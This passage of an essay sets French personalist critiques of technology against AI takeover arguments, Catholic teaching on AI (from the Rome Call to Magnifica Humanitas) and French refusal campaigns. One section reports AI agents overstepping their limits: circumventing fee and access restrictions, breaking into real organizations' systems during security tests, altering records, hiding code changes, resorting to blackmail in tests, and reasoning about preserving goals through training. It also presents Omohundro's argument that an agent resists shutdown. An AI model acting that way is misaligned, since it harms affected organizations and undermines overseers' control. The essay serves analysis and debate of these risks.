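Takeover scenarios extend this reasoning. Almost any long task is easier with more money, more access and fewer interruptions, and an agent that has been switched off cannot finish its task. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore resist being switched off even if it had no wish to live. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument in 2008, when there was no system to test it on.

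### What agents did in 2026

There is now some evidence, much of it from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that did things nobody had intended. Some worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, which is very close to the case of the fortieth price. Others submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

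Anthropic had already reported more serious cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. When researchers later edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

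Yet Anthropic also found that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they were given. They did not coordinate with other agents or try to conceal evidence, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. The models seem to have taken somebody else's goal much too far, and there is little sign that they had a plan beyond the exercise.

This also happened in a similar exercise, in which the British government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

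Other behaviour is harder to trace to an instruction. Anthropic calls it "agentic misalignment" when a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's request, for instance by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Its case studies include an agent that altered records and another that hid a code change. In earlier tests with invented scenarios, leading models from several companies resorted to blackmail, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on that test.

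*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without any prompting, about how its present actions might change future models through training. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers' own. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended and so keep those goals. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of the model's efforts to work out what would earn a reward.

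The agents in these cases pursued ends in the only sense that a takeover requires, which refutes the claim that machines have none. Claude entered organizations' systems, and the effect on those organizations was the same whether or not it has a will in Mounier's sense. The cases don't show that a takeover is near, because the agents' aims were mostly narrow, and in the security tests people had asked them to attack something and had removed the usual safeguards.

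Ellul's theory describes these agents fairly well, although he ruled them out. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success selects methods by results alone, much as his technicians do. An agent trained this way will respect a fee or a rule only to the extent that its training also rewarded doing so. Ellul was wrong to assume that such a process must always depend on people to carry it out.

### Who answers for an escaped bull?

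A personalist can reply that people remain responsible for everything the agents did, and the details support this. Somebody misconfigured the security tests. The British institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards that customers get, because that is normal in such tests. Talk of a machine that "went rogue" can easily make readers forget these decisions.

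The reply is correct, but it does not show that the machines did nothing. Since 1804 the French Civil Code has made the owner of an animal liable for the damage it does, even if it has strayed or escaped. If a farmer's bull breaks through a fence and tramples a garden, the farmer must pay for the damage, whether or not the bull had a will. The neighbours can hold the farmer responsible and still consider the bull dangerous.

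Revolt stories therefore hide human responsibility only when the teller leaves out the farmer, as some headlines do. Yudkowsky and Soares don't hide it, since they blame the companies building superhuman AI and want governments to stop them.

Denying that machines pursue goals can hide responsibility as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company built after the security incidents, a program that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Engineers had a reason to build it only because they accepted that a model might try to escape. A manager who believed that machines merely do what people tell them would have checked the instructions, found nothing wrong and left the test environment's security unchanged.

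The French critics have a stronger case when they say that responsibility gets lost among many people. An outside partner had built the tests in which all four cases of unauthorized access occurred, someone made an error in the settings, and the people who ran the models followed the usual procedure. This resembles the situation that Charbonneau and Ellul's manifesto helps to explain, in which a tenant whose landlord is an insurance company has nobody to argue with. Here, though, investigators could reconstruct what happened, partly because every step had left a transcript. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts.

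### Is a lost inner life the worst loss?

No experiment can settle whether freedom and inner life matter more than anything else, but it is reasonable to think they do. Many people who have never heard of personalism would refuse a drug that made them permanently content and obedient.

But it does not make present harms a higher priority than a takeover, as the argument requires. A takeover that killed everyone would end all inner life on earth and prevent anyone from being free in future. Someone who ranks freedom highest has at least as much reason to fear that outcome as someone who only wants people to be comfortable.

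Bernanos could consistently think that a docile world would be worse than a dead one, because he believed in an immortal soul. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his disciples not to fear those who kill the body but cannot kill the soul. Charbonneau did not share this belief, so he could not defend the view in the same way. Even for a Christian, the belief does not make the death of everyone a small matter, and the Vatican has warned of autonomous weapons that could threaten humanity's survival.

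### Are people becoming robots?

Researchers can now test parts of the claim that people lose their freedom by adapting to technique. In this tradition, robotization means that people come to want, think and obey as a mechanical order requires. Nobody has a measure of that, but loneliness, dependence and the ability to work without help are related to it.

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran the largest recent survey on AI companions. Between 28 May and 21 August 2026, they questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 82 percent had used it to look something up. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

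Bernanos might have felt vindicated by that last result, but the researchers warned against drawing that conclusion. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may cause both. According to the local news report *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), the researchers drew random samples in only two of the countries and used non-random online panels in the other fourteen, so the percentages may not hold for all young people in those fourteen. The Pinterest Impact Fund supported this study of life online.

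Much in the same survey does not fit the picture of a robotized generation. In the typical country, 93 percent of respondents had a close friend whom they saw in person. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half had used AI no more than a few times in the past month. In most countries, young people who had an artificial friend most often rated the relationship as middling. Almost half of the Australians with such a friend rated the relationship highly, compared with 12 percent of the Poles.

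Attachment to phones and platforms was more clearly linked to unhappiness. The researchers measured attachment by the time people spent on their favourite platform, their use of it in bed at night, and how lost they felt without a phone. Among the most attached, 42 percent reported marked loneliness, against 20 percent of those with low attachment, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper article. But home life mattered more than any online habit. Young people who had comfortable family finances, felt safe at home and got on well with a parent or carer rated their lives 3.4 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than those in the opposite situation. That figure would have supported Mounier's view that people blamed machines for much that came from the social order.

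In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Very few were looking for companionship from AI, since 84.4 percent said they used it most often for productivity.

The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time with them. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI, and was if anything larger (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). If giving up AI made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large only two or three times in a hundred. This evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming, so another team should repeat the experiment. The participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have felt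 less lonely because they expected to.

A personalist would be most interested in the participants' own explanations: during the two weeks, they had asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to AI. For example, a man who cannot get a spreadsheet to add up might ask a colleague, who fixes it and mentions that her son has started school. The next month, he does her a small favour in return. With an AI assistant, he gets the spreadsheet fixed sooner but never hears about the son, and the two stop talking without anyone having decided that they should. This is a small example of the adaptation Ellul described. It supports him better than anything in the Gallup survey, because the participants mostly used AI for work and had not set out to replace anyone.

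Loneliness differs from an inability to think for oneself, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues came closer to testing in a field experiment published in 2025. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints its designers had prepared with teachers, and the rest with only their books and notes. Compared with books and notes alone, the ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 percent and the hinting version by 127 percent. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books and notes, and they did not realize that they had learned less. The pupils who had received hints did about as well as those with only books and notes.

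Bernanos feared that people would give up thinking without noticing, and a small part of what he feared happened in those classrooms. But the version that gave hints largely removed the harm, as Mounier would have hoped. Bernanos could ask which version a company would rather sell. Since July 2025, ChatGPT has had a study mode that guides pupils towards an answer, but a pupil in a hurry can switch it off.

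The evidence supports a modest version of the claim about adaptation. Using AI can leave people with less company and less skill, often without their noticing. After two weeks without it, people regained some of the company they had lost, which counts against the idea that they are already too enclosed to turn back. No study has followed children who grew up with these systems, the group Bernanos would have worried about most.

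### Losing control without a revolt

People could also lose control of their societies even if no machine rebelled and human minds stayed intact. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI step by step.

They start from the observation that economies, states and cultures now serve human wishes fairly well, and ask why. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The more important reason, they think, is that these systems cannot run without people. In 1789 Louis XVI summoned the Estates General because he needed taxes that his subjects would no longer pay on the old terms. In 1936 the workers who occupied Renault won concessions because nobody else could build the cars. The king and the company had reason to listen to these people whether or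 not they cared about them.

AI could remove that need. A firm whose rivals let AI make faster and cheaper decisions must do the same or lose business. AI labour can be copied, is available at night and requires no social security contributions. Families and employers expect this and spend less on training people for work that AI may soon do, which makes them depend on AI sooner. As wages shrink, people can spend less, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

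Kulveit and colleagues stress that each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Voters might use the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies enriched by AI could spend some of that money to influence the state and public opinion. Making every AI system obedient to its owner would not solve the problem, because each owner would still face pressure to hand over more to AI.

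Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The researchers think this could end in human extinction.

Much of this could come from Ellul. Nobody plans the result. The firm that keeps its human managers disappears for the same reason as the farmer who goes on milking by hand. The systems also support one another, so a reformer cannot easily change just one. The milder outcome would look like success by the usual economic measures, which Ellul would have called part of the bluff.

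The two accounts differ over whether the system depends on people. Ellul's technical system does, so it shapes them through schooling, propaganda and pleasant devices until they fit. A clerk in that system keeps his job but loses his independence of mind. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger that begins when the system no longer depends on people. The clerk may then still think for himself and disagree with everything the government does, but his disagreement has no effect because nobody needs his work, his taxes or his consent.

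The personalists also judge institutions by a different standard from Kulveit and colleagues, who call a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want and say they are not judging whether it is just. Bernanos's paradise of the robots would count as fully aligned by that definition, since its inhabitants want only what the machines can provide. The personalists add the concern that a society could keep people in charge and give them everything they asked for, but still have taught them to ask for very little.

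Kulveit and colleagues make a claim that is easier to check than anything in Ellul. They report that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI is making workers unnecessary, that share should start to fall and keep falling. If it stays near 60 percent while AI does more and more work, that would count against their account of the economy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection has some force, because millions of people who lost their incomes would presumably resist, and they would still have the vote for much of the process. A revolt could stop the data centres before any institution had become independent of people. Kulveit and colleagues do expect resistance, but they think it would weaken as people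 lost the means to resist. Much depends on whether people would revolt before they lost those means, and nobody knows whether they would.

### Two dangers at once

Only one part of the tradition's argument, the claim that machines have no ends, would be a reason to think a takeover less likely, and it is false of systems that pursue goals without a will. The rest of the argument does not support the tradition's conclusion. People do lose something by adapting to AI, and builders are still responsible for what they build, but neither fact makes a takeover less likely. Present harms may still deserve priority for other reasons, for example because they are certain or because people know better how to reduce them.

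The two dangers can also reinforce each other. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to detect fraud, and an official must approve each decision to stop a payment. In the first month she reads the files and overrules the agent thirty times. The agent improves, her superiors notice that she is slow, and after two years she approves two hundred cases a day and has forgotten how to read a file. She has become something like the official in Mounier's lecture who crosses out names in red pencil. If the agent then begins to stop payments for reasons other than fraud, say because closed cases count as successes, she is the person who is supposed to notice, but her robotization has made the error harder to catch.

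The remedies can conflict, however. Closely monitoring everyone who uses a powerful model might catch a dangerous agent, but it would also increase the supervision that Charbonneau feared. A government that banned only AI companions would help some lonely teenagers but do nothing to prevent a takeover by the most capable agents.

Keeping the official able to refuse would reduce both dangers. Besides her signature, this requires giving her fewer cases, practice at judging some without the agent, and a superior who does not count each refusal against her. All of this costs money, and an office will find it hard to pay if it competes on cost with one that has dropped the official altogether.

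## Human dignity in Catholic teaching on AI, from the Rome Call to Magnifica Humanitas

The Catholic Church has brought the French critics' concern for the person to a far larger audience than any of them had. Vatican departments and two popes have published texts on AI since 2020. In September 2026, Pope Leo XIV cited Bernanos in front of President Macron. The Church's texts rest on an idea of human worth that is firmer than Mounier's idea of the person, but less useful for judging what a machine does to someone.

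### Worth that does not depend on performance

*Dignitas Infinita* ("Infinite Dignity"), an April 2024 declaration from the Vatican's doctrinal office, distinguishes four senses of dignity. Ontological dignity is the worth a person has simply by existing. Moral dignity depends on how a person uses their freedom, social dignity on the conditions they live in, and existential dignity on whether their life feels worth living.

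Suppose a woman picks orders in a warehouse, where a headset allows her nine seconds at each shelf and software docks her pay when she goes to the toilet. Her employer is violating her social dignity. If she starts hiding a slower colleague's parcels to improve her own ranking, she damages her moral dignity. After a year of this, she may feel that her life is worth nothing. Her ontological dignity remains equal to her manager's throughout, and a robot that picks four times as fast does not reduce it.

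AI progress therefore cannot threaten this kind of worth. If people mattered because they reason better than anything else, each new model would lower their value a little, and those who reason badly would always have had less. Catholic teachers have usually insisted on this point when discussing infants, the unconscious and people with dementia, but it applies equally to a mathematician whom a program has surpassed.

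Like Mounier, the Church bases this dignity on the belief that God made human beings in his own image. The doctrinal office also holds that reason alone can recognize this dignity. That is harder to show, since a sceptic can ask why belonging to one species should give someone a worth that nothing else has. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights asserts equal dignity without arguing for it.

Ontological dignity has no degrees, so Bernanos's docile citizen has as much of it as a saint. Mounier, however, thought that people could live more or less fully as persons. Because nothing can reduce ontological dignity, it cannot show whether a particular machine has harmed anyone. It establishes that the warehouse worker is owed decent treatment, but to say what that treatment is, a Catholic needs something more like Mounier's questions about what the worker's job allows her to decide and answer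 for.

### What came from France and what came from Guardini

Maritain is the clearest link between French personalism and papal teaching. He helped Mounier launch *Esprit*, and Pope Paul VI cited his *Integral Humanism* in *Populorum Progressio*, the 1967 encyclical (a papal letter with high teaching authority) on development. In 1947 Maritain led the French delegation to a Unesco conference in Mexico City. He liked to tell how people with violently opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of human rights, on condition that nobody asked for their reasons.

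Mounier's own influence is harder to trace because so many Catholics came to use his vocabulary. But *Laudato si'* (2015), Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, quotes a member of Mounier's circle, Paul Ricoeur. Ricoeur was a Protestant philosopher who wrote for *Esprit* and lived in the community that Mounier had founded outside Paris.

Francis's main source on technology, though, was Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born priest who taught in Germany. Francis had once begun a doctoral thesis on him, and *Laudato si'* repeatedly quotes his book *The End of the Modern World*. In the 1920s Guardini wrote a series of letters from Lake Como, where factories were appearing among the old villages. He contrasted a sailing boat, whose crew must work with the wind, with a steamer that can ignore it. He grieved for what was disappearing, much as Duhamel did a few years later, but he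 ended by telling readers to accept the new age and give it a human form, a position closer to Mounier's.

Francis drew on Guardini to develop the idea of the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating every reality as an object of technical control. A forester who thinks this way sees a wood as cubic metres of timber, and if someone complains about the lost birdsong, he treats that as another technical problem. Francis thought the habit had spread from laboratories to the economy and politics. In *Laudate Deum* (2023) he applied the idea to AI, writing that the latest innovations start from the notion of a human being without limits.

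Much of what *Laudato si'* says about technology could have come from Ellul, whom it does not cite. Francis argues that technical products are not neutral, because they create a framework that shapes how people live, and that using technology as a mere instrument is now almost inconceivable. A few paragraphs later, he says that people have the freedom to limit and direct technology, citing cooperatives of small producers that choose cleaner methods. The two statements are in tension, as are Ellul's last chapter and his foreword to the American edition. Francis gives much more weight to the hopeful statement, and he needs to, because asking governments to act would be pointless if they could not.

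### From a pledge to a demand for a treaty

The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on medical and moral questions, organized the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a joint pledge by the Vatican and companies. The academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, signed it on 28 February 2020 with Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly of IBM, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's minister for innovation. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and the network equipment company Cisco signed in 2024.

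The signatories accepted six principles. AI should be explainable (transparency), take everyone's needs into account (inclusion), be free of bias (impartiality), work reliably, and protect security and privacy. Those who design and deploy it should act responsibly. Few people would reject any of these principles, and the Call created no inspections or penalties to enforce them.

By the end of 2023, Francis was asking for a binding international treaty on AI in his World Day of Peace message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023). He was already mentioning catastrophe too. In the Italian text, reprinted by the Diocesi di San Miniato (2023), he writes that technical progress gives people unprecedented control over reality, and that some of the resulting possibilities may put human survival at risk.

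The following June, Francis told the G7 leaders that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference, while a human being can also decide (Holy See, 2024). He said that decisions call for practical wisdom and should always remain with people. He gave the example of a judge deciding whether to let a prisoner serve the rest of a sentence at home. A program can estimate from past cases how likely the prisoner is to reoffend, but Francis objected that people change and can surprise those who judge them.

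A statistician would answer that the program already allows for surprises, since it gives a probability, and that judges also rely on past cases, sometimes with more prejudice. Francis's argument is stronger if it concerns who is responsible for the result. The prisoner can cite a judge's reasons and hold the judge to them. But the prisoner loses this protection if the judge merely signs what the program recommends, so keeping the decision with a human being requires much more than a signature.

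Francis also told the G7 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and the Vatican's position on this is about as definite as any government's.

### What Antiqua et Nova says about intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture, was the Holy See's first long treatment of how artificial and human intelligence differ. It argues that AI researchers define intelligence by what a system can do, whereas the Christian tradition defines it by how a whole person engages with reality, through the body, relationships with others and a desire for truth. Following Thomas Aquinas, the note distinguishes *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth. A pupil can check every line of a geometrical proof without yet seeing why the theorem has to be true, which takes *intellectus*.

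Summing up the note for the Vatican's newspaper, Tornielli (2025) writes in *AI* that AI is a tool that performs tasks but does not think. He considers the name "artificial intelligence" misleading. LaPresse's *Holy See* (2025) quotes the note's claim that AI's computing abilities are "only a fraction" of what the human mind can do. The note also lists moral discernment and authentic relationships among the things AI cannot reproduce.

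The claim about a fraction is the weakest of these because new programs can challenge it. Ellul also listed what computers could not do, and programs soon did most of it. Moral discernment is harder to test, since a model can give sound advice about a quarrel between sisters without showing whether it understood the quarrel. The two departments would call this the difference between performance and understanding. But if no performance could reveal that difference, it gives an employer or a minister very little basis for a decision.

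The Vatican's case for human dignity does not rest on machines being unable to think. The note warns against valuing people for the work they can do, and says their worth does not depend on their skills or achievements. If a machine could think, a warehouse worker would still be owed what she is owed now, though theologians would have to ask what the machine was owed.

Near its end, the official Vatican document *Antiqua et Nova* quotes Bernanos's sentence about the growing number of people who learn from childhood to want only what machines can give. It connects the sentence with a tendency to forget whatever cannot be counted, which Mounier had also seen as the main danger of machines. The quotation comes from Bernanos's polemical writing, though the Vatican had known him mostly as a novelist. Francis liked to cite him in public, and Farina (2018) reports that Macron brought the pope an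 old Italian edition of *The Diary of a Country Priest* on his first visit.

Ten days after the note appeared, Francis sent a message to the Paris AI summit that Sadin opposed with his counter-summit. He asked the organizers of later summits to look more closely at AI's effects on human relationships and information (Holy See, 2025, Spanish text).

### Leo's encyclical

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on the condition of industrial workers that began modern Catholic social teaching. According to Catholic Outlook's article *Magnifica Humanitas*, the new encyclical differs from *Antiqua et Nova* mainly in its authority. *Antiqua et Nova* was a note of guidance written by two Vatican departments, whereas an encyclical makes AI part of the Church's social doctrine, alongside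 wages, property and war.

Atienza (2026), in *What does Magnifica Humanitas say to Catholics today?*, describes the encyclical as being about society in a time of AI, including new forms of poverty, and not only about AI itself. Atienza singles out its quotations from Guardini and *The Lord of the Rings*. Francis also drew on Guardini, so that influence continues under his successor.

*Magnifica Humanitas an encyclical as revolutionary as AI*, from the Paris think tank Institut Delors, calls the text a "lengthy indictment" whose targets include the trade in personal data, the effect of social media algorithms on the young, the pursuit of maximum profit at the expense of dignity, and transhumanism, the project of overcoming human limits by technical means. Nearly all of these are current harms or attitudes. But France 24's *Pope Leo warns AI must be “disarmed” in landmark encyclical* (2026)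 focuses on war, reporting Leo's warning that AI could deepen conflicts between countries as well as dehumanize society.

The first of Leo's two proposals, according to Institut Delors, is political control of AI through a new kind of cooperation between states, free from the obsession with power. *Antiqua et Nova* had invoked subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a larger authority should leave to smaller ones whatever they can manage. Charbonneau and Ellul, who wanted a federation of small groups, would have liked that principle. It also allows for worldwide rules, because local authorities cannot regulate a model that people use in every country. But it provides no way to keep the worldwide authority small, the difficulty Charbonneau faced.

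The second proposal is to teach young people to "fast" from AI. This recalls the ascetic city of 1935, but a fast is temporary. Someone who goes two weeks without AI learns what she relied on it for and whether she can do without it, and can then decide how much to use it again. The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks and became less lonely gives the idea some support, but its participants had agreed to take part. A school that imposed the same rule on fifteen-year-olds might get a different result.

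### Bernanos at the Élysée

Leo XIV began his visit to France at the Élysée Palace on 25 September 2026. In the official text, *Apostolic Journey to France* (Leo XIV, 2026), he praises the country's humanism, the craftsmen who rebuilt Notre-Dame, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations had proclaimed in Paris. He grants that technical development has greatly improved living conditions over the centuries. He also visited the headquarters of Unesco, which Maritain had influenced as a diplomat.

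Pope Leo attributed the phrase "paradise of machines" to Bernanos, though several headlines that day presented it as the pope's own. Zazoom's *Bernanos citato dal Papa all' Eliseo e il rischio di un Paradiso* (2026) reproduces a paragraph from the Vatican's news service in which Leo says that Bernanos sensed the risk of blind obedience and irresponsibility becoming master of a "Paradise of Machines". Leo adds that French civilization had worked for centuries to escape it by forming free men who were fully responsible for their actions.

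The paraphrase is close to *La France contre les robots*, except that Leo adds the word "blind" to Bernanos's "obedience". A pope could hardly condemn all obedience, since monks and priests promise to obey. The added word also improves the argument, because a nurse who follows a surgeon's instructions with good reason to trust him is obedient but still responsible, and Bernanos did not object to that kind of obedience.

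Leo's repetition of Bernanos's compliment to France was courteous to his hosts and gave them a reason of their own to care about the subject. Macron had spent years presenting France as a country that welcomes AI companies. Leo was now citing a French author, whose work Macron himself had given to the previous pope, on what those companies' machines might do to citizens.

News summaries made the pope's warning sound more like a takeover scenario than his quoted words do. According to the summary above the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a ‘paradise of machines’* (2026), the pope said that AI should remain a tool rather than displace or ultimately destroy humanity. PBS News' *Pope opens France trip with warning that a ‘paradise of machines’* (2026) lists AI alongside a nuclear arms race and other threats to life. The words quoted directly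 in Rothschild's *Pope* (2026) are milder, describing machines as "invading and conditioning our daily lives". This quotation and the lines on Bernanos concern what becomes of people who live with machines.

Ontological dignity also commits its supporters to positions beyond AI. Boursorama's *A l'Elysée, le pape Léon XIV offensif sur la laïcité, l'IA* (2026) reports that in the same speech Leo attacked "the offer of a programmed death", in a country that had been debating assisted dying for years. To him this was the same principle, because a dying person's worth does not depend on what they can still do. When French campaigners for assisted dying speak of dying with dignity, they mean keeping control and avoiding degradation, which the doctrinal office would class as existential dignity. Many French people could consistently agree with the pope on AI and disagree with him on assisted dying,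 but they would need another account of why a person outranks a machine.

### Too close to the companies, or too hostile to what they make?

The suspicion that the Vatican is too friendly to AI companies has some basis. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, joined Leo at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope thanks Olah for coming and accepts, in the name of the Church, his invitation "to walk together", which is valuable publicity for Anthropic.

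The Rome Call has a longer record, which is mixed. In June 2020, four months after signing, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, but its chief executive attributed the decision to the debate on policing after the murder of George Floyd. In August 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft, which had promised five years earlier to respect privacy, investigated only after the press reports and cut off some of the unit's services in September. Nothing in the public record shows that the pledge changed either company's decision, though it may have influenced others that were never made public.

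However, the popes have asked for things that companies dislike. Their calls for a binding treaty and political control go well beyond the six principles, and Leo's complaints about profit would be strange from someone the industry had captured. The Church also has a practical reason to talk to Olah, who is known for research into what happens inside AI models, because it needs people who can explain these systems if it wants to judge them. It would lose less credibility if it also gave a place on such platforms to others, such as the workers who label disturbing images for the companies.

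The opposite criticism predates the AI texts. When *Laudato si'* appeared, R. R. Reno, the editor of the American religious magazine *First Things*, called it perhaps the most anti-modern encyclical since the nineteenth century. He thought Francis had condemned the scientific and technical project as a whole. The passages on the technocratic paradigm support his reading. Francis praises medicine, engineering and communications in the same chapter, but he treats them as welcome products of a mentality he considers sick, and he says little about how people could have had the products without the mentality.

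The Institut Delors, which favours European integration, jokes approvingly that *Magnifica Humanitas* could be the work of Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who promoted the EU's AI Act. An entrepreneur who thinks European rules have driven talent to California would take the same comparison as an accusation. The two disagree about whether regulation works, which a doctrine of dignity cannot settle.

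### Does the teaching put present harms first?

*Antiqua et Nova* comes closest to explicitly ranking AI risks. In its discussion of war, it calls lethal autonomous weapons a grave ethical concern. It adds that some AI researchers see an existential risk in technology that could act in ways that threaten whole regions or even humanity, and says this danger demands serious attention. It then describes such risks as theoretical and calls the misuse of AI by malicious people more immediate and pressing.

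The note ranks dangers by how soon they may come and leaves open which would be worse. It also compares existential risk with deliberate misuse, which the two departments discuss in the context of war. The "pressing" side of that comparison would include a regime using AI to design a plague, along with many other dangers that nobody would call present harms. It is therefore a misreading to cite the note as evidence that the Church puts teenage loneliness ahead of human survival.

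The word "theoretical" was easier to defend in January 2025, before AI agents had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. The Vatican's description of AI as a tool does not explain such cases well, because a tool like a hammer does not look for another way in. The note's sentence about technology that could "act" fits them better.

Human dignity does not by itself set priorities. If each person's worth is infinite, as the title of the 2024 declaration puts it, then adding more people does not increase the total, and the doctrine cannot prove by arithmetic that eight billion deaths are worse than one. Catholics believe they are worse on the basis of other principles, such as the duty to protect the common good and what *Laudato si'* calls justice between generations. Those principles make human extinction a very serious matter, even if it is unlikely.

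The Church has already reasoned in this way about nuclear weapons. At Hiroshima in 2019, Francis said possessing them is immoral, as well as using them, though no country had dropped one in war for 74 years. By the same reasoning, if the danger were real, it would be wrong to build a machine that might kill everyone, even before it killed anyone. At least one of the Vatican's advisers has drawn a similar conclusion. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who helped prepare the Rome Call, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

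## Refusal in practice: Catholic ecologists and French campaigns against AI

Leo XIV wants states to control AI and wants young people to fast from it. Some French campaigns go further and refuse certain technologies. A few are Catholic and call their cause integral ecology, the idea that care for nature, for the poor and for the human person is one task. Most are secular, and several of the secular groups show no documented influence from Ellul or Charbonneau.

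### What counts as refusal

Suppose a university buys an AI system for marking essays. A history lecturer refuses it, in the political sense, when she tells her department that she will not mark with it, gives her reasons in public and asks others to join her. If she quietly leaves it switched off, she is abstaining, and her colleagues may never notice. If she cuts the cable to the server room, she is committing sabotage. If she campaigns for a rule that markers must tell students when they use it, she wants regulation, because she accepts the system and is arguing about the terms of its use.

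The University of Montpellier's *IAg*, a 2026 radio programme named after the French abbreviation for generative AI, similarly defines conscientious objection as a person's refusal to take part in something that conflicts with fundamental values, a refusal that becomes collective once people share it publicly.

These categories overlap. A ban is a regulation, but it also makes some people's refusal binding on everyone else. Sabotage also imposes a refusal on others, but without a vote. In January 2026 the Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, attacked power cables in Berlin, partly because of AI's demand for electricity. The attack cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, according to counter-terrorism researchers at ICCT.

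### *Limite* and the Catholic idea of limits

French Catholics were using the phrase "integral ecology" before *Laudato si'* made it famous in 2015. Lesch's *Französische Kontroversen zur Programmatik einer ganzheitlichen Ökologie* traces it to the journalist Falk van Gaver, who was using it by 2007. In 2014 Gaultier Bès, Marianne Durano and Axel Rokvam put it in the subtitle of a manifesto, *Nos limites* ("Our Limits"). All three had campaigned against the 2013 law that opened marriage to same-sex couples.

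Flipo (2019), in *Limite*, finds that the Catholic ecologists wanted to keep the boundaries between men and women, between humans and animals, and between what people may sell and what they may not. They attacked consumerism and technology at length. They supported vegetable-box schemes and the protesters occupying the site of a planned airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, near Nantes.

The reasoning seems to be that markets and technology both expand by removing limits, so anyone who resists the removal of one limit should resist the removal of others. But people can want limits for different reasons. Charbonneau wanted to limit growth because he thought it would leave people no freedom. Bès and his co-authors thought people need roots, which they found in family, religion and nation. Someone could therefore oppose a motorway for Charbonneau's reason without objecting to same-sex marriage.

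The magazine *Limite* followed in September 2015, edited by Paul Piccarreta. It had about a hundred pages, came out roughly four times a year and printed around 3,000 copies. Lesch notes that *Philosophie Magazine* sells more than ten times as many every month.

Piccarreta, a convert from a modest and partly North African family, told Flipo that he felt he belonged to the left but was tired of its debates. He wanted to bring ecology and social questions to conservatives, so he avoided a cover that would frighten them off. The result was an odd mixture. One contributor was a Muslim socialist, and the ninth issue carried a defence of the policies of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, and a warm report on Montessori schools.

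The Catholic ecologists drew selectively on the older critics. *Nos limites* cites Bernanos among several writers of the right. Flipo says that Bès and his co-authors kept only Charbonneau's assumption that a couple consists of a man and a woman. They did not mention that Charbonneau's friend Ellul had defended a medical centre that provided abortions, and had supported assisted reproduction despite his religious views. *Limite* made more use of Charbonneau and Ellul. Its writers often cited them in favour of a third way between capitalism and state socialism, and a special issue took its title almost word for word from Seuil's 2014 collection of their early texts.

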